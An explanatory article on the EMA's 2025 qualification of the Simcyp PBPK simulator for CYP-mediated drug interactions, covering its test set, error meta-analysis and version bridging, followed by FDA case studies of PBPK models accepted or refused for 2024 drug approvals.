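The FDA's acceptance of the ibrutinib simulations covered ibrutinib alone. The next company to use the same software had to defend it again, although the equations for the liver and gut had not changed. Platform qualification avoids this repetition. A regulator tests the software once for a stated context of use, and any company whose drug fits that context can then cite the result.

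Simcyp, the PBPK software behind the ibrutinib simulations, was the first simulation platform qualified in Europe. The EMA's committee for human medicines adopted the *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) on 24 July 2025. The procedure began in March 2023, and Certara, which sells Simcyp, had to answer three lists of issues. The agency published most of that exchange as annexes, so outsiders can follow the argument.

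A company that cites the opinion still has to show that its drug falls within the scope and that the software is accurate enough for the decision at hand. In every qualified use, the company must also run the first clinical interaction study in a series, so Certara's announcement that Simcyp simulations can now replace these studies is true only of the later ones.

### Three uses, each tied to a trial

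The opinion covers version 19 of Simcyp and six groups of CYP enzymes: CYP1A2, CYP2C8, CYP2C9, CYP2C19, CYP2D6 and CYP3A4/5. It concerns average effects in healthy adults who take the drug on an empty stomach or by injection. The three contexts of use are:

1. The new drug is the one affected. Simcyp predicts what weak and moderate inhibitors do to it, once a trial has measured the effect of a strong inhibitor of the same enzyme.
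2. The new drug is a competitive inhibitor, which occupies the enzyme and lets go again. Simcyp predicts its effect on other drugs, once a trial has measured its effect on a sensitive substrate, a drug that depends almost entirely on that enzyme.
3. The new drug is a mechanism-based inhibitor, which puts the enzyme permanently out of action. Simcyp again predicts the effect on other drugs, after a trial with a sensitive substrate.

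In the first case the trial measures fm, as the ketoconazole trial did for ibrutinib. In *Initial Qualification Procedure* (2023), Certara described the strong inhibitor as the worst case because weaker inhibitors of the same enzyme should have a smaller effect.

The second case works similarly, except that the trial corrects Ki. Suppose a new drug reaches five times its true Ki in the liver, but the laboratory measured a Ki half as large, so the model puts the drug at ten times its Ki. For a sensitive substrate with an fm of 0.95, the interaction formula gives a ratio of 7.3 with the laboratory Ki and 4.8 with the true one, and a trial would detect the difference. For a drug with an fm of 0.5, the ratios are 1.8 and 1.7. The company can therefore correct Ki using a trial with the sensitive substrate, then use the corrected value to predict interactions with less sensitive drugs, where an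 error in Ki matters less.

A trial is even more necessary for mechanism-based inhibition, because the result also depends on how fast the body replaces the lost enzyme. If the inhibitor destroys a tenth of the enzyme per hour, the share that remains in the long run is k / (k + 0.1), where k is the enzyme's natural replacement rate per hour. Modellers have used values of k for CYP3A4 in the liver as far apart as 0.0077 and 0.0193. The lower value leaves 7% of the enzyme and the higher 16%, so for a substrate with an fm of 0.95 the predicted ratios are 8.5 and 4.9. Certara (2024) reported that simulations with the lower value over-predicted interactions, and that the higher value, combined with new laboratory measurements, improved the predictions.

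If the simulation misses the trial's ratio by more than 1.25-fold, the modeller may adjust fm, Ki or the rate of enzyme destruction until the two agree. The match is then no longer evidence for the model, because the model was adjusted to produce it. For fm, the EMA would prefer a second trial on a different enzyme, since a larger share for one enzyme means a smaller share for the rest. Bristol Myers Squibb asked the agency to relax a similar 1.25-fold expectation for predictions of the drug taken alone to twofold in some contexts. The agency left the text as it was, according to its *Overview of comments received on the draft Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025).

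Certara had also asked for a fourth context of use, in which laboratory data would be enough to waive the trial of a new drug as an inhibitor. According to *Initial Qualification Procedure* (2025), Certara's slides for a meeting that January, the EMA asked how often different laboratory methods would disagree and how to weigh them when they did. The final opinion does not include this use, which Certara lists among its future priorities.

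### The test set

To measure Simcyp's accuracy, Certara searched a University of Washington database for trials in which an inhibitor of one of the six enzymes raised exposure to another drug, the substrate, by more than 20%. It kept the trials for which Simcyp already had ready-made descriptions, called compound files, of both drugs. It excluded trials in patients, case studies, trials with tiny doses and "cocktail" trials, which give volunteers several test drugs at once. This left 124 different pairs, drawn from 28 inhibitors and 46 substrates, including ibrutinib. Because of the 20% threshold, the test hardly measures how often Simcyp predicts interactions that don't occur.

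The documents give different totals for the trials. The final matrix has 246, of which 181 concern competitive inhibition and 65 mechanism-based inhibition. The statistical analysis used 220, because the other reports gave too little information on how much the ratio varied between participants. The error estimates in the opinion are based on these 220. Certara's *Simcyp V19 Model-Based Bias and Uncertainty Analyses for AUC and Cmax* (2025) starts from 252 trials and drops 32, leaving the same 220. An earlier version of the matrix, from December 2023, had 255.

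Certara had built the compound files over 20 years, and where laboratory data alone gave poor predictions, its modellers had adjusted fm or the inhibition parameters to fit a trial. Counting that trial as a test would have overstated the software's accuracy, so the EMA asked Certara to name the trial behind each adjusted parameter. Certara's *Third List of Issues Simcyp Simulator* (2024) states that none of those trials remains in the final matrix, "at least to the best of our knowledge!" Certara also gave the agency the simulation files and the published trial reports so that it could check. Even so, the simulations were not forecasts, because many of the trial results were already in print while Certara's modellers were still choosing parameters, and knowing the results can influence such choices.

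The final matrix leaves out the complex interactions that the first one included. In some, the inhibitor also blocks a transporter, a protein that carries the drug across cell membranes. In others, it blocks an enzyme and also makes the body produce more of it. The measured ratio then combines two effects, and a model can match it by getting both wrong in opposite directions. Leaving these cases out made the test easier to interpret but limits the qualification to drugs with simple interactions. A company has to show that its drug is one of them before it can cite the opinion.

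Data were scarce even for the simple cases. Certara wrote in its *Response Document* that finding enough suitable substrates and inhibitors was one of its biggest problems. The matrix has 93 trials for CYP3A4/5 but only 17 for CYP2C8, and none for mechanism-based inhibition of CYP1A2.

### The argument over metrics

Certara first reported accuracy in the way the field usually does, by counting how many predictions fell close to the measured ratio. These shares come from the December 2023 matrix:

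| Share of predicted AUC ratios | Competitive (187 trials) | Mechanism-based (68 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2-fold of the measured ratio | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Within 1.5-fold | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Within 1.25-fold | 72.7% | 69.1% |

The EMA's reviewers objected that such counts treat all trials alike. A trial in six volunteers can easily report a ratio of 2.6 when the true average is 2.0, and a perfect prediction then counts as a miss at the 1.25-fold level. The twofold band is too lenient for weak interactions. If a drug raises exposure 1.8-fold, a model that predicts no interaction is still within twofold. For its graphs, Certara proposed a stricter criterion for weak and moderate inhibition. At the Amsterdam workshop, the EMA's Pieter Colin added that the uncertainty of a prediction should depend on the question, which a single pass rate cannot reflect.

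Certara defended its numbers only mildly. In 2023 it wrote that one of them, the average absolute fold error, did not seem "particularly useful in decision making", and that it reported the measure because other studies did. It had considered giving larger trials more weight but decided against it because trials of the same pair of drugs differed in dose and timing. It also argued that how accurate a prediction must be depends on how much extra drug exposure patients can tolerate. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how far to trust the software.

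The way out came from a small analysis in the same reply. Certara had estimated how much results varied between similar trials, using six pairs of drugs that several teams had studied. The agency suggested fitting a model of this kind to the whole matrix. Certara did so in June 2024, and EMA staff then recoded the model, tried several alternatives and published the code. The method is a Bayesian meta-analysis, which pools many trials and gives a range of plausible values for each quantity it estimates. For each trial it assumes:

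ln(measured ratio) = ln(predicted ratio) − b + random error

variance of the random error = v + s²/n

Here b is Simcyp's average over-prediction, v is the variance between trials, s² is the variance between people and n is the number of participants. If s is 0.4, s²/n is 0.027 with six participants and 0.003 with sixty. The estimate of v for competitive inhibition is 0.032, so the larger trial counts about 1.7 times as much as the smaller one. Participants beyond sixty add little, because v doesn't depend on the size of the trial.

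The table gives the results for the AUC ratio, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| | Competitive | Mechanism-based |
|---|---|---|
| Average over-prediction | 5.8% (1.9% to 10%) | 4.2% (−3.6% to 13%) |
| Imprecision | 18% (14% to 22%) | 25% (18% to 34%) |

Simcyp therefore overestimates interactions slightly, which is usually the safer direction for toxicity. Imprecision is the typical scatter that remains after correcting for that bias. It combines the software's errors with real differences between trials, such as who took part and when they took the drugs. Certara cannot separate the two with these data, so it treats 18% and 25% as upper limits on the software's imprecision. Results for peak concentrations were similar, though imprecision for mechanism-based inhibition rose to 30%.

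### A predicted ratio of 1.5

The two levels of imprecision can lead to different decisions. Suppose Simcyp predicts a ratio of 1.5, and up to twice the normal exposure is safe for patients.

For a competitive inhibitor, correcting for the bias gives 1.5 / 1.058, or 1.42. The remaining scatter is √0.032, or 0.18, on the log scale. A 90% range extends 1.645 times that far in each direction, which gives 1.42 × e^(±0.295), or 1.06 to 1.90. For a mechanism-based inhibitor, the same steps give 1.44 × e^(±0.412), or 0.95 to 2.17. Certara's full calculation, which also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates, gives 1.06 to 1.91 and 0.95 to 2.18.

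The software predicted the same value for both inhibitors, but the chance that the true average exceeds the limit of 2 is about 3% for the competitive inhibitor and 9% for the mechanism-based one. If a regulator accepts a risk of up to 5%, only the competitive inhibitor passes. At that threshold, the highest acceptable prediction is 1.5 for a competitive inhibitor and 1.3 for a mechanism-based one. The EMA offered 5% only as an example and expects companies to justify their own threshold.

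This calculation is for the average patient. Simcyp also simulates how the ratio differs from person to person, and the analysis found a much larger error there, with real variability about twice what the software predicted. If the average ratio is 1.5 and individual ratios vary by 30%, about one person in six would have more than double the normal exposure. A simulation with half that variability would predict about one in 37. The estimate of the error is very uncertain, with a range from 0.53-fold to 7.5-fold, and Certara attributes part of the problem to the quality of the published data. The EMA excluded variability between people from the qualification.

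### One error rate for six enzymes

The figures of 5.8% and 18% apply to every enzyme in the opinion. Certara had also fitted a version of the model, designed by the EMA, that estimated each enzyme separately. Converted to percentages, its results for competitive inhibition are:

| Enzyme | Trials analysed (both types) | Average over-prediction | Imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP1A2 | 39 | 7% | 15% |
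| CYP2C8 | 17 | 3% | 18% |
| CYP2C9 | 19 | 6% | 12% |
| CYP2C19 | 23 | 11% | 40% |
| CYP2D6 | 40 | 18% | 26% |
| CYP3A4/5 | 82 | 1% | 18% |

For CYP2C19, the pooled figures look too optimistic. Using that enzyme's own estimates, a predicted ratio of 1.5 has a 90% range of roughly 0.7 to 2.5, and the upper end is well above the safety limit of 2. Estimates for single enzymes are uncertain, especially with so few trials, but this one is still a reason for caution.

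The bias is largest for CYP2D6, and inherited differences may explain part of it. A CYP2D6 inhibitor has no effect in people without working CYP2D6, so including them lowers the average measured effect. Many trials did not record which participants these were. At Novartis's request, the EMA added a note that the opinion does not support claims about such groups.

The agency pooled the enzymes because separate estimates did not clearly improve the model's predictions. The versions with and without separate enzymes scored almost equally on the standard statistical measures. The scores did not clearly favour separating the two types of inhibition either, but the agency kept them apart because it expected mechanism-based inhibition to be harder to predict. Knowledge of the mechanism settled both choices, because an inhibitor works in the same way whichever enzyme it blocks, whereas mechanism-based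 inhibition destroys the enzyme and so adds a process that the model must also represent correctly.

Certara had supported pooling with an experiment inside the software. It took the model of theophylline, a drug that CYP1A2 breaks down, and reassigned both the drug and three inhibitors to a different enzyme, CYP2E1. The predicted ratio changed little for the weak inhibitor (1.46 to 1.56) and the moderate one (2.03 to 2.07), but rose substantially for the strong one (3.83 to 5.35). The experiment tests only whether Simcyp applies its equations consistently. Trials are needed to show whether the numbers for each enzyme are equally good, and the table above suggests that they are not. The EMA advised extra caution where the clinical data are very limited.

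### What the EMA did not examine

In M15's terms, the Simcyp opinion mainly covers a large validation exercise. The agency excluded verification and Certara's quality control from its review. It reviewed the description of the virtual population and the compound files, and judged the population information adequate.

The evidence that the code works is therefore indirect. A serious error in the parts that these simulations use would probably have spoiled many of the 220 predictions, but an error in a part that they rarely use could go unnoticed. *Qualification of the Simcyp platform* (Jamei, 2025) describes Certara's own checks. While developing each version, the company continuously tests the software on more than 6,000 scenarios and compares the results with those of earlier versions. Such comparisons are good at catching accidental changes, but not mistakes that have been there from the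 start.

The virtual volunteers are healthy North European adults, and the opinion also excludes other populations. When Bristol Myers Squibb asked what companies should do about those populations, the EMA replied that the scope was already clear. Enzymes outside the CYP family, transporters and drugs that increase enzyme production are out of scope too.

Ibrutinib shows why these limits matter. In a simulation, erythromycin, a mechanism-based inhibitor, raised ibrutinib exposure 8.6-fold, while the measured rise was 3.0-fold. If the opinion's error rates applied to the simulated rise, its 90% range would be about 5.5 to 12.5, well above the measured value. The EMA's qualification covers neither patients with blood cancers, in whom the rise was measured, nor the much older version of the software used for the simulation, so a reviewer can infer very little from the error rates about a case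 like this.

### Bridging to versions 20 to 24

Certara releases a new version of Simcyp every year, and by October 2025 it had reached version 24. The qualification of version 19 does not automatically extend to later versions. Under the EMA's rule, a company that shows a later version complies with the "qualification space" of version 19 may not need to justify its methods from scratch, though it may have to update the uncertainty analysis. The agency did not set a numerical test for compliance.

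*Assessing Cross-Version Simcyp Simulator Prediction Performance Using a Bioequivalence Framework* (2026), by Jamei, Brochot and colleagues at Certara, proposes a way to compare versions of Simcyp, based on the test regulators use to decide whether a generic tablet matches the original. The team re-ran the simulations in versions 20 to 24, for 220 AUC ratios and 159 peak ratios, and checked whether each version's average prediction lay within 80% to 125% of version 19's. All five versions passed easily. The mean predicted AUC ratio was 3.53 in version 19 and ranged from 3.46 to 3.58 in the others.

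This is good evidence that the versions agree on average, but the test can miss changes in the predictions for individual pairs of drugs. Suppose a new version raised half of the predictions by a third and cut the other half by a quarter. The changes would cancel on the log scale, and with 220 ratios the new version would still pass. A plot of one version against the other would show these changes. Jamei and colleagues include such a plot for versions 19 and 24, but the criterion does not require one.

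The comparison also uses version 19 as its reference and leaves out the trial results. Jamei's preliminary figures from 2025 compare versions 19 and 24 with the ratios measured in 92 CYP3A4 trials. Version 19 under-predicted the ratios by 2% on average and version 24 by 7%. The difference is small relative to the overall scatter, but it is in the less safe direction, and an equivalence test between versions is not designed to detect it. Refitting the EMA's meta-analysis for each new version would be more informative, and the code is already public.

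### Open code as the basis of trust

Open Systems Pharmacology is the group behind the free PBPK program PK-Sim. According to EMA, its speaker at the workshop, Stephan Schaller, argued that no universal qualification framework exists, so trust should come from public code, documented algorithms, automated tests and validation by many institutions. Jamei described Simcyp as a "glass box", meaning that Certara documents and publishes the science behind it, though customers do not receive the source code.

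Open code would help most with verification, which the EMA left out. Outsiders could look for mistakes in seldom-used parts of the program and see exactly what had changed between versions, without relying on the vendor's own tests. This would be useful to a regulator because new versions come out every year.

Opening the code would do less to check the numbers that go into the model. Ibrutinib's prediction for patients with liver disease was wrong because of how the software described those patients. Only trials could show how wrong it was, even to a reader who had gone through every line of flawless code. Open code also needs people with the time and skill to read it. The strongest evidence for Simcyp is its performance on 220 trials, and a secret program can be tested that way as well as a public one. Inspecting code and testing predictions against trials are complementary, and neither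 Certara nor Open Systems Pharmacology offers a good reason to do only one.

Jan-Frederik Schlender, also of Open Systems Pharmacology, argued that platform qualification is most valuable for standardised uses, while many models, QSP models in particular, have to be tailored to each case. Some participants also doubted that developers get enough in return for the effort of qualification. The EMA does not require qualification, and companies can still submit models one case at a time.

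### How often reviewers find uncertainty treated adequately

The Simcyp analysis is much more thorough than usual. The EMA paid a group of universities and agencies, the CONFIRMS consortium, to study how drug developers and regulators deal with uncertainty. For the consortium, Klinglmueller, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Review of regulatory procedures*, searched the EMA's public assessment reports and letters of scientific advice. They found 87 procedures in which regulators had discussed a model's uncertainty, covering 108 models. Most of the discussions were brief. Regulators appeared to consider the treatment of uncertainty adequate for 50 models (46%) and inadequate for 26 (24%). Their view of the other 32 was unclear.

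These figures are weak evidence about PBPK models, because only ten of the 108 models were PBPK and three were QSP. Most were population pharmacokinetic models, which are curve fits that also estimate how patients differ. The review also left out procedures in which regulators did not discuss uncertainty, so 46% is probably too high as a share of all submissions. An "inadequate" rating did not necessarily mean rejection, particularly when a later trial would test the model's conclusion. The public documents are summaries, so reviewers may have examined the models more closely than the documents show.

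The consortium's literature review, summarised in EMA's *Uncertainty quantification for complex models supporting regulatory decision making* (2025), found few established methods for complex models. The CONFIRMS Consortium's *A simulation study protocol to evaluate the performance characteristics* (2025) describes its plan to test the Simcyp type of meta-analysis on simulated data. The project finished in October 2026.

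At the workshop, Colin encouraged the use of model-based analysis in all future qualifications. The method requires many trials that test the same kind of prediction, which are available for drug interactions but not for most other uses. For complex models with few clinical data, the workshop panel suggested the simpler approach of working out the worst plausible case and checking whether the decision would still hold.

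## Same software, different verdicts: PBPK models the FDA and EMA limited or refused

The EMA's opinion on Simcyp covers only the inhibition of CYP enzymes. Companies also use the program for many other purposes, and they have to defend each one separately. Six of the 50 new drugs the FDA approved in 2024 had a PBPK model in the file, and all six models were built in Simcyp. Li and colleagues read the FDA's reviews of these drugs and found that the reviewers had accepted some simulations and refused others, sometimes for the same drug.

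| Drug | Treats | Simulations the FDA accepted | Simulations it refused or doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seladelpar | Primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease | Effect of enzyme inhibitors on the drug | Effect of transporter inhibitors on the drug |
| Deuruxolitinib | Severe alopecia areata (hair loss) | Effect on the drug of CYP2C9 and CYP3A4 inhibitors and inducers, and of inherited differences in CYP2C9 | None |
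| Vorasidenib | Slow-growing brain tumours | Effect of CYP1A2 inhibitors and inducers on the drug | The drug's effect on CYP3A4, CYP2C8 and CYP2B6 |
| Alyftrek (three drugs in one tablet) | Cystic fibrosis | Effect of CYP3A inhibitors and inducers, in adults | The same in children under 40 kg; the drug's effect on CYP2C9 |
| Acoramidis | A heart disease caused by a misfolded protein | None | The drug's effect on CYP2C9; effect of inducers on the drug |
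| Inavolisib | Breast cancer | None | The drug's effect on CYP3A |

All six drugs reached the market, so no refusal cost a company its approval. The price was a more cautious label, or another trial.

The table gives the verdicts as Li and colleagues, a secondary source, report them, but the drugs' labels offer a check on several points. Li and colleagues are almost certainly wrong about why the FDA gave Alyftrek a boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind. They attribute it to the use of unvalidated PBPK models to set dosing for patients under 40 kilograms, but boxed warnings are for dangers to patients, and Alyftrek's is about liver injury.

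### Deuruxolitinib: the wrong enzyme

Deuruxolitinib is an older drug, ruxolitinib, with eight hydrogen atoms replaced by deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In a standard laboratory study, the company exposed it to human liver enzymes to estimate how much each one contributes to breaking it down. The result for the enzyme CYP3A4 was 87%, which looked plausible because an earlier PBPK model of ruxolitinib, in *Drug-drug interaction (DDI) assessments of ruxolitinib* (2019), started from 75% for CYP3A4 and 19% for CYP2C9.

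The itraconazole trial implied that CYP3A4's share was only 21%, so the laboratory figure of 87% was about four times too high. Weak inhibition by itraconazole is not a credible explanation for the difference. For a share of 87% to produce a rise of only 1.27-fold, itraconazole would have to leave about three-quarters of the CYP3A4 working, but it raised ibrutinib exposure tenfold.

The company therefore made CYP2C9 the main enzyme in its model, responsible for 76% of the drug's metabolism. The FDA label, *LEQSELVI (deuruxolitinib) tablets, for oral use* (2026), attributes the last 3% to CYP1A2. But the itraconazole trial measured only the CYP3A4 share, so it could not show which enzymes handle the other 79%. Li and colleagues note that nobody had directly confirmed that another enzyme, CYP2C19, plays no part.

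A second trial shows how easily the mistake could have survived. Rifampin, which makes the body produce more of several enzymes, cut deuruxolitinib exposure by 78%, to 0.22 of normal. To apply the formula to an inducer, one multiplies each enzyme's share by the factor by which the enzyme increases. Suppose, for illustration, that rifampin raises CYP3A4 fivefold and affects nothing else. The original shares then give

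1 / (0.87 × 5 + 0.13) = 0.22

Now suppose that it raises CYP3A4 tenfold and CYP2C9 threefold. The corrected shares give

1 / (0.21 × 10 + 0.76 × 3 + 0.03) = 0.23

Both models fit the rifampin result, so a company with only that result could have kept the wrong one and described it as validated against a clinical trial. An itraconazole trial could distinguish them because itraconazole acts mainly on one enzyme, and the most it can raise the drug's exposure depends on that enzyme's share of the drug's clearance.

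The company used its new shares to simulate effects it had not measured. In the simulations, the strong CYP2C9 inhibitor sulphaphenazole raised exposure threefold, and exposure was double the normal level in poor metabolizers, people who inherit two poorly working copies of the CYP2C9 gene. Li and colleagues call the threefold figure a successful prediction, but the FDA's label describes the effect of CYP2C9 inhibitors as "estimated" and the higher exposure in poor metabolizers as expected "based on modeling". Both figures also depend on how much enzyme activity remains. With a 76% share, exposure would rise 4.2-fold if CYP2C9 stopped working altogether, and would double if the enzyme kept about a third of its normal activity. The company gave all its virtual poor metabolizers the same amount of enzyme, although real ones vary.

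The FDA accepted the model anyway, because the sensible decision is the same whether exposure in poor metabolizers rises twofold or fourfold. Exposure to deuruxolitinib rises in proportion to the dose, so a twofold rise would give a poor metabolizer on the approved 8 milligrams roughly the exposure that other people get from 16. The agency did not approve even the 12-milligram dose, on which four trial patients developed blood clots in their veins between weeks 52 and 98. It bars the drug for poor metabolizers and for anyone on a moderate or strong CYP2C9 inhibitor.

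The FDA relied on the itraconazole trial to let patients take deuruxolitinib with a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, and on the simulation for the CYP2C9 prohibitions. An error in the simulation would therefore mostly deny the drug to people who could have taken it safely, which is a real harm but a smaller one than a clot. Poor metabolizers make up about 2% to 3% of White populations. Every patient also needs a gene test before starting, although the FDA has not cleared any test for this purpose. The missing measurement may stay missing, because the FDA (2025) advises makers of generic versions to exclude poor metabolizers from their studies.

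This case counts against a common argument that reviewers can trust mechanistic models because the mechanism makes sense. The original mechanism did make sense, and it agreed with what modellers believed about a nearly identical drug. A reviewer who checked every equation and line of code would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in one measured input. Researchers exposed it by blocking one enzyme in people and measuring the result.

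Li and colleagues are uneasy that the company then adjusted the model to fit the trial that had contradicted it. They describe the change as an empirical calibration that leaves the gap between the laboratory and clinical results unexplained. Fitting a trial is no evidence for a model that can be adjusted to match any result. But the trial is good evidence for the 21% independently of the model, which is then needed only to calculate what that share implies for other combinations. The inference that CYP2C9 accounts for nearly all the rest is weaker, but the FDA relied on it only to restrict use.

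### Seladelpar: right about enzymes, wrong about transporters

The enzyme part of the seladelpar model held up. CYP2C9 is the main enzyme that breaks down the drug, and CYP2C8 and CYP3A4 contribute less. In the simulation, sulphaphenazole raised exposure 3.71-fold, which by the simple formula implies a CYP2C9 share of at least 73%. No trial had tested a strong inhibitor of CYP3A or CYP2C8, so the company simulated them with its assumptions pushed to extremes. Exposure rose at most 1.84-fold for CYP3A and 1.95-fold for CYP2C8, under the twofold limit of concern. By the same formula, those rises would require shares of 46% and 49%, which cannot both be true if CYP2C9 has 73%. The worst cases therefore assumed much larger shares for these two enzymes than the company's own model allowed, which is a good reason to believe that strong inhibitors of either one would raise exposure less than twofold.

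The evidence for the CYP2C9 figure is thinner. Li and colleagues write that a trial with a strong CYP2C9 inhibitor backed the model, but the label, FDA's *LIVDELZI (seladelpar) capsules, for oral use*, reports no such trial. It reports one with fluconazole, a moderate inhibitor of both CYP2C9 and CYP3A4, which raised exposure 2.4-fold. Predicting a strong inhibitor from a moderate one is the reverse of what the EMA qualified Simcyp to do, and it is riskier, because an error in the share grows as the inhibitor gets stronger. Not much depended on it here. In the January 2026 version of the label, the FDA asks doctors only to monitor patients who take strong CYP2C9 inhibitors. (Li and colleagues report a stricter rule, to avoid the combination, which may come from an earlier version.)

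The model was less accurate for interactions involving transporters. Probenecid, a gout drug, blocks some of them. When volunteers took it with seladelpar, their exposure to seladelpar doubled and its peak concentration rose 4.69-fold. The simulated ratios were 1.04 and 1.09, or practically no change.

The label helps explain the miss. The simulation had probenecid block transporters only in the kidney, but less than 0.01% of a dose of seladelpar leaves the body unchanged in the urine, so blocking them could hardly change the drug's predicted concentration. The real effect must have happened elsewhere. In the trial, the drug's volume of distribution (the volume it appears to spread through) fell from 127 litres to 50, which suggests that probenecid kept seladelpar out of the tissues or let more of it in from the gut. The FDA's reviewers asked the company to add both processes, distribution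 and absorption, to the model.

The company could not repair the model as easily as deuruxolitinib's developer had. Five known transporters carry seladelpar. Cyclosporine, which blocks three of them, raised exposure 2.1-fold in a trial, and the simulation fell well short of that too. Because cyclosporine blocks the three together, the company could not tell from the result which one needed correcting in the model. Itraconazole had worked as a test because it isolated one enzyme, but few transporter inhibitors are as selective.

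The reviewers did not hold the failure against the rest of the model, because trials with probenecid and cyclosporine had made the simulation unnecessary for these drugs. The FDA based its advice that doctors avoid probenecid on the trial. In other cases it has relied on transporter simulations. Zhu gives two examples, both of a new drug's effect on other drugs: the cancer drug mobocertinib's effect on digoxin and dabigatran, and the HIV drug cabotegravir's effect on drugs carried by two kidney transporters. Transporters figured in 30 of the 116 uses of PBPK that Li and colleagues counted for 2020 to 2024, so the weakness is not marginal.

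### Vorasidenib and inavolisib: when a drug makes the body produce more enzyme

Some drugs switch on the genes for CYP enzymes, and liver cells then produce more of them. Modellers usually describe the effect like this:

R = 1 + E × I / (I + C)

R is the enzyme's level as a multiple of normal, I is the inducer's concentration, E is the largest possible extra production of the enzyme, and C is the inducer concentration that gives half of E. The AUC ratio for a drug that the enzyme breaks down is then 1 / [fm × R + (1 − fm)].

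For a drug with an fm of 0.95, doubling the enzyme reduces exposure to 0.51 of its original level, and a fourfold rise reduces it to 0.26. A known fm limits how much an inhibitor can raise exposure, but an inducer's effect is limited only by E, the fold increase in the enzyme. Laboratories measure E in liver cells from a few donors, who can differ a great deal.

This is why the FDA could accept one half of the vorasidenib model and refuse the other. The enzyme CYP1A2 breaks down vorasidenib. The model predicted a tenfold rise in exposure with the strong CYP1A2 inhibitor fluvoxamine, which implies that the enzyme accounts for at least 90% of the drug's clearance. It predicted a fall of about 40% with the inducers rifampin and phenytoin. Many trials have shown how strongly these two old drugs induce enzymes.

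Vorasidenib is itself a new inducer. In the laboratory it raises the production of five CYP enzymes, according to *Characterization of the drug drug interaction potential of vorasidenib via PBPK modelling*, a conference abstract by staff at Certara and Servier, the drug's maker. Servier had adjusted E for CYP3A4 to match clinical data, but the FDA's reviewers did not think this made the predictions for untested drugs reliable. They also rejected the simulated effect on bupropion, an antidepressant that CYP2B6 breaks down, because nobody had validated the ready-made description of bupropion that the company had taken from Simcyp.

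Without a usable prediction, the FDA assumed that the interaction could matter. On the June 2026 label, it tells doctors to avoid combining vorasidenib with CYP3A drugs that stop working after a small fall in concentration, and it advises patients who cannot avoid hormonal contraceptives to also use a nonhormonal method.

Inavolisib is harder still, because it both destroys CYP3A and makes the body produce more of it. The enzyme's long-run level, relative to normal, is R × k / (k + d), where R is the factor by which production increases, and k and d are the rates of replacement and destruction. Suppose an invented drug has d equal to k. Destruction alone would halve the enzyme level, so if R is 2, the two effects cancel exactly. For a second drug with an fm of 0.95, the predicted exposure ratio is then 1.0, meaning no interaction. If R is really 3, exposure to the second drug falls by about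 a third, and if R is 1.3, it rises by half. A modest error in one laboratory number can change both the size and the direction of the interaction, so the patient may get too little or too much of the second drug.

The laboratory data for inavolisib could not support that kind of precision. The company tested liver cells from three donors, but the drug crystallised at high concentrations, so the cells never reached their maximum response. The company then used the data from only one donor, without giving a biological reason. Zhu describes the choice of one value from a broad reported range as difficult to assess.

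The company offered a clinical check using palbociclib, a cancer drug that patients take with inavolisib. But CYP3A is only one of several routes by which the body removes palbociclib. When the FDA's reviewers increased the simulated induction enough to halve exposure to midazolam, the usual CYP3A probe, exposure to palbociclib hardly changed. The model would therefore have passed the palbociclib test whether or not it had induction right. Agreement with data is evidence for a model only if a wrong model would have disagreed, which reviewers can check by running the wrong model.

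Li and colleagues write that the FDA required interaction trials of inavolisib. The current label, which the FDA revised in April 2026, has no section on drug interactions and doesn't explain what came of those trials.

### Acoramidis: a result that depended on one number

Acoramidis inhibits CYP2C9, the enzyme that breaks down the active form of the blood thinner warfarin. The company wanted to estimate the size of this effect with simulations instead of a trial. Using the inhibition constant (Ki) measured in the laboratory, the simulations predicted that exposure to CYP2C9 drugs would rise more than twofold. When the company or reviewers lowered Ki tenfold, the predicted rise was more than fivefold.

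The simple formula is also sensitive to Ki. With an fm of 0.9 and an inhibitor at 1.25 times its Ki, the ratio is 2.0. If the true Ki is a tenth of that, the inhibitor is at 12.5 times its Ki and the ratio is 6.0. Roche's simulations of alectinib had passed the same kind of test. The FDA was no more certain of alectinib's Ki than of acoramidis's, but the uncertainty hardly affected the answer for alectinib, whereas for acoramidis it left open whether the interaction was manageable or dangerous.

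The reviewers recommended a trial. The EMA would have wanted one too, because the use of Simcyp it has qualified for new inhibitors starts with a trial on a sensitive drug. Until a trial settles the question, the FDA's label gives doctors only general advice to consider monitoring patients on sensitive CYP2C9 drugs more often.

How the body breaks down acoramidis itself was just as uncertain. The company estimated from laboratory and mass-balance studies that another enzyme family, the UGTs, accounts for about 30% of the breakdown, but it had no interaction trial to confirm this. For lack of data, it also assumed that rifampin induces three UGT enzymes equally. To match both single and repeated doses, it entered two different clearance values with no biological reason for the difference. The FDA accepted a similar refitting for deuruxolitinib, but an interaction trial had measured the deuruxolitinib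 number, and no such trial supported the numbers for acoramidis. The maker's page for doctors, Attruby's *Dosing & Safety*, advises against combining the drug with UGT inducers.

### Children: more parameters and fewer trials

To simulate a child, modellers keep the drug parameters and replace the description of the body. Organs are smaller and blood flows lower, which anatomy and imaging can establish fairly well. The difficult part is enzyme maturation. Newborns have little of some enzymes, and the amount per gram of liver rises with age at a different pace for each one. The liver's capacity to remove a drug is roughly

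capacity in the child = capacity in the adult × (child's liver weight / adult's liver weight) × maturation

where maturation is the child's enzyme level per gram as a fraction of the adult's.

Uncertainty about maturation makes the dose uncertain too. For example, if maturation is 0.5, a one-year-old with a 0.35-kilogram liver has about 11% of the capacity of an adult with a 1.6-kilogram liver, so the child should get about 11% of the adult dose to match adult exposure. If maturation is really 0.8, that dose gives 63% of the intended exposure. If it is 0.3, the dose gives 167%.

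Drug interactions also change as children mature. Suppose that in adults CYP3A4 clears 90% of a drug and the kidneys clear 10%, so that blocking CYP3A4 completely can raise exposure tenfold. In an infant whose CYP3A4 is at 40% of the adult level and whose kidneys, relative to body size, already work like an adult's, CYP3A4's share is 0.36 / 0.46, or 78%, and a complete block can raise exposure at most 4.6-fold. A trial in adults measures this share (fm) only for adults, and researchers would be reluctant to give healthy infants a strong inhibitor to measure theirs.

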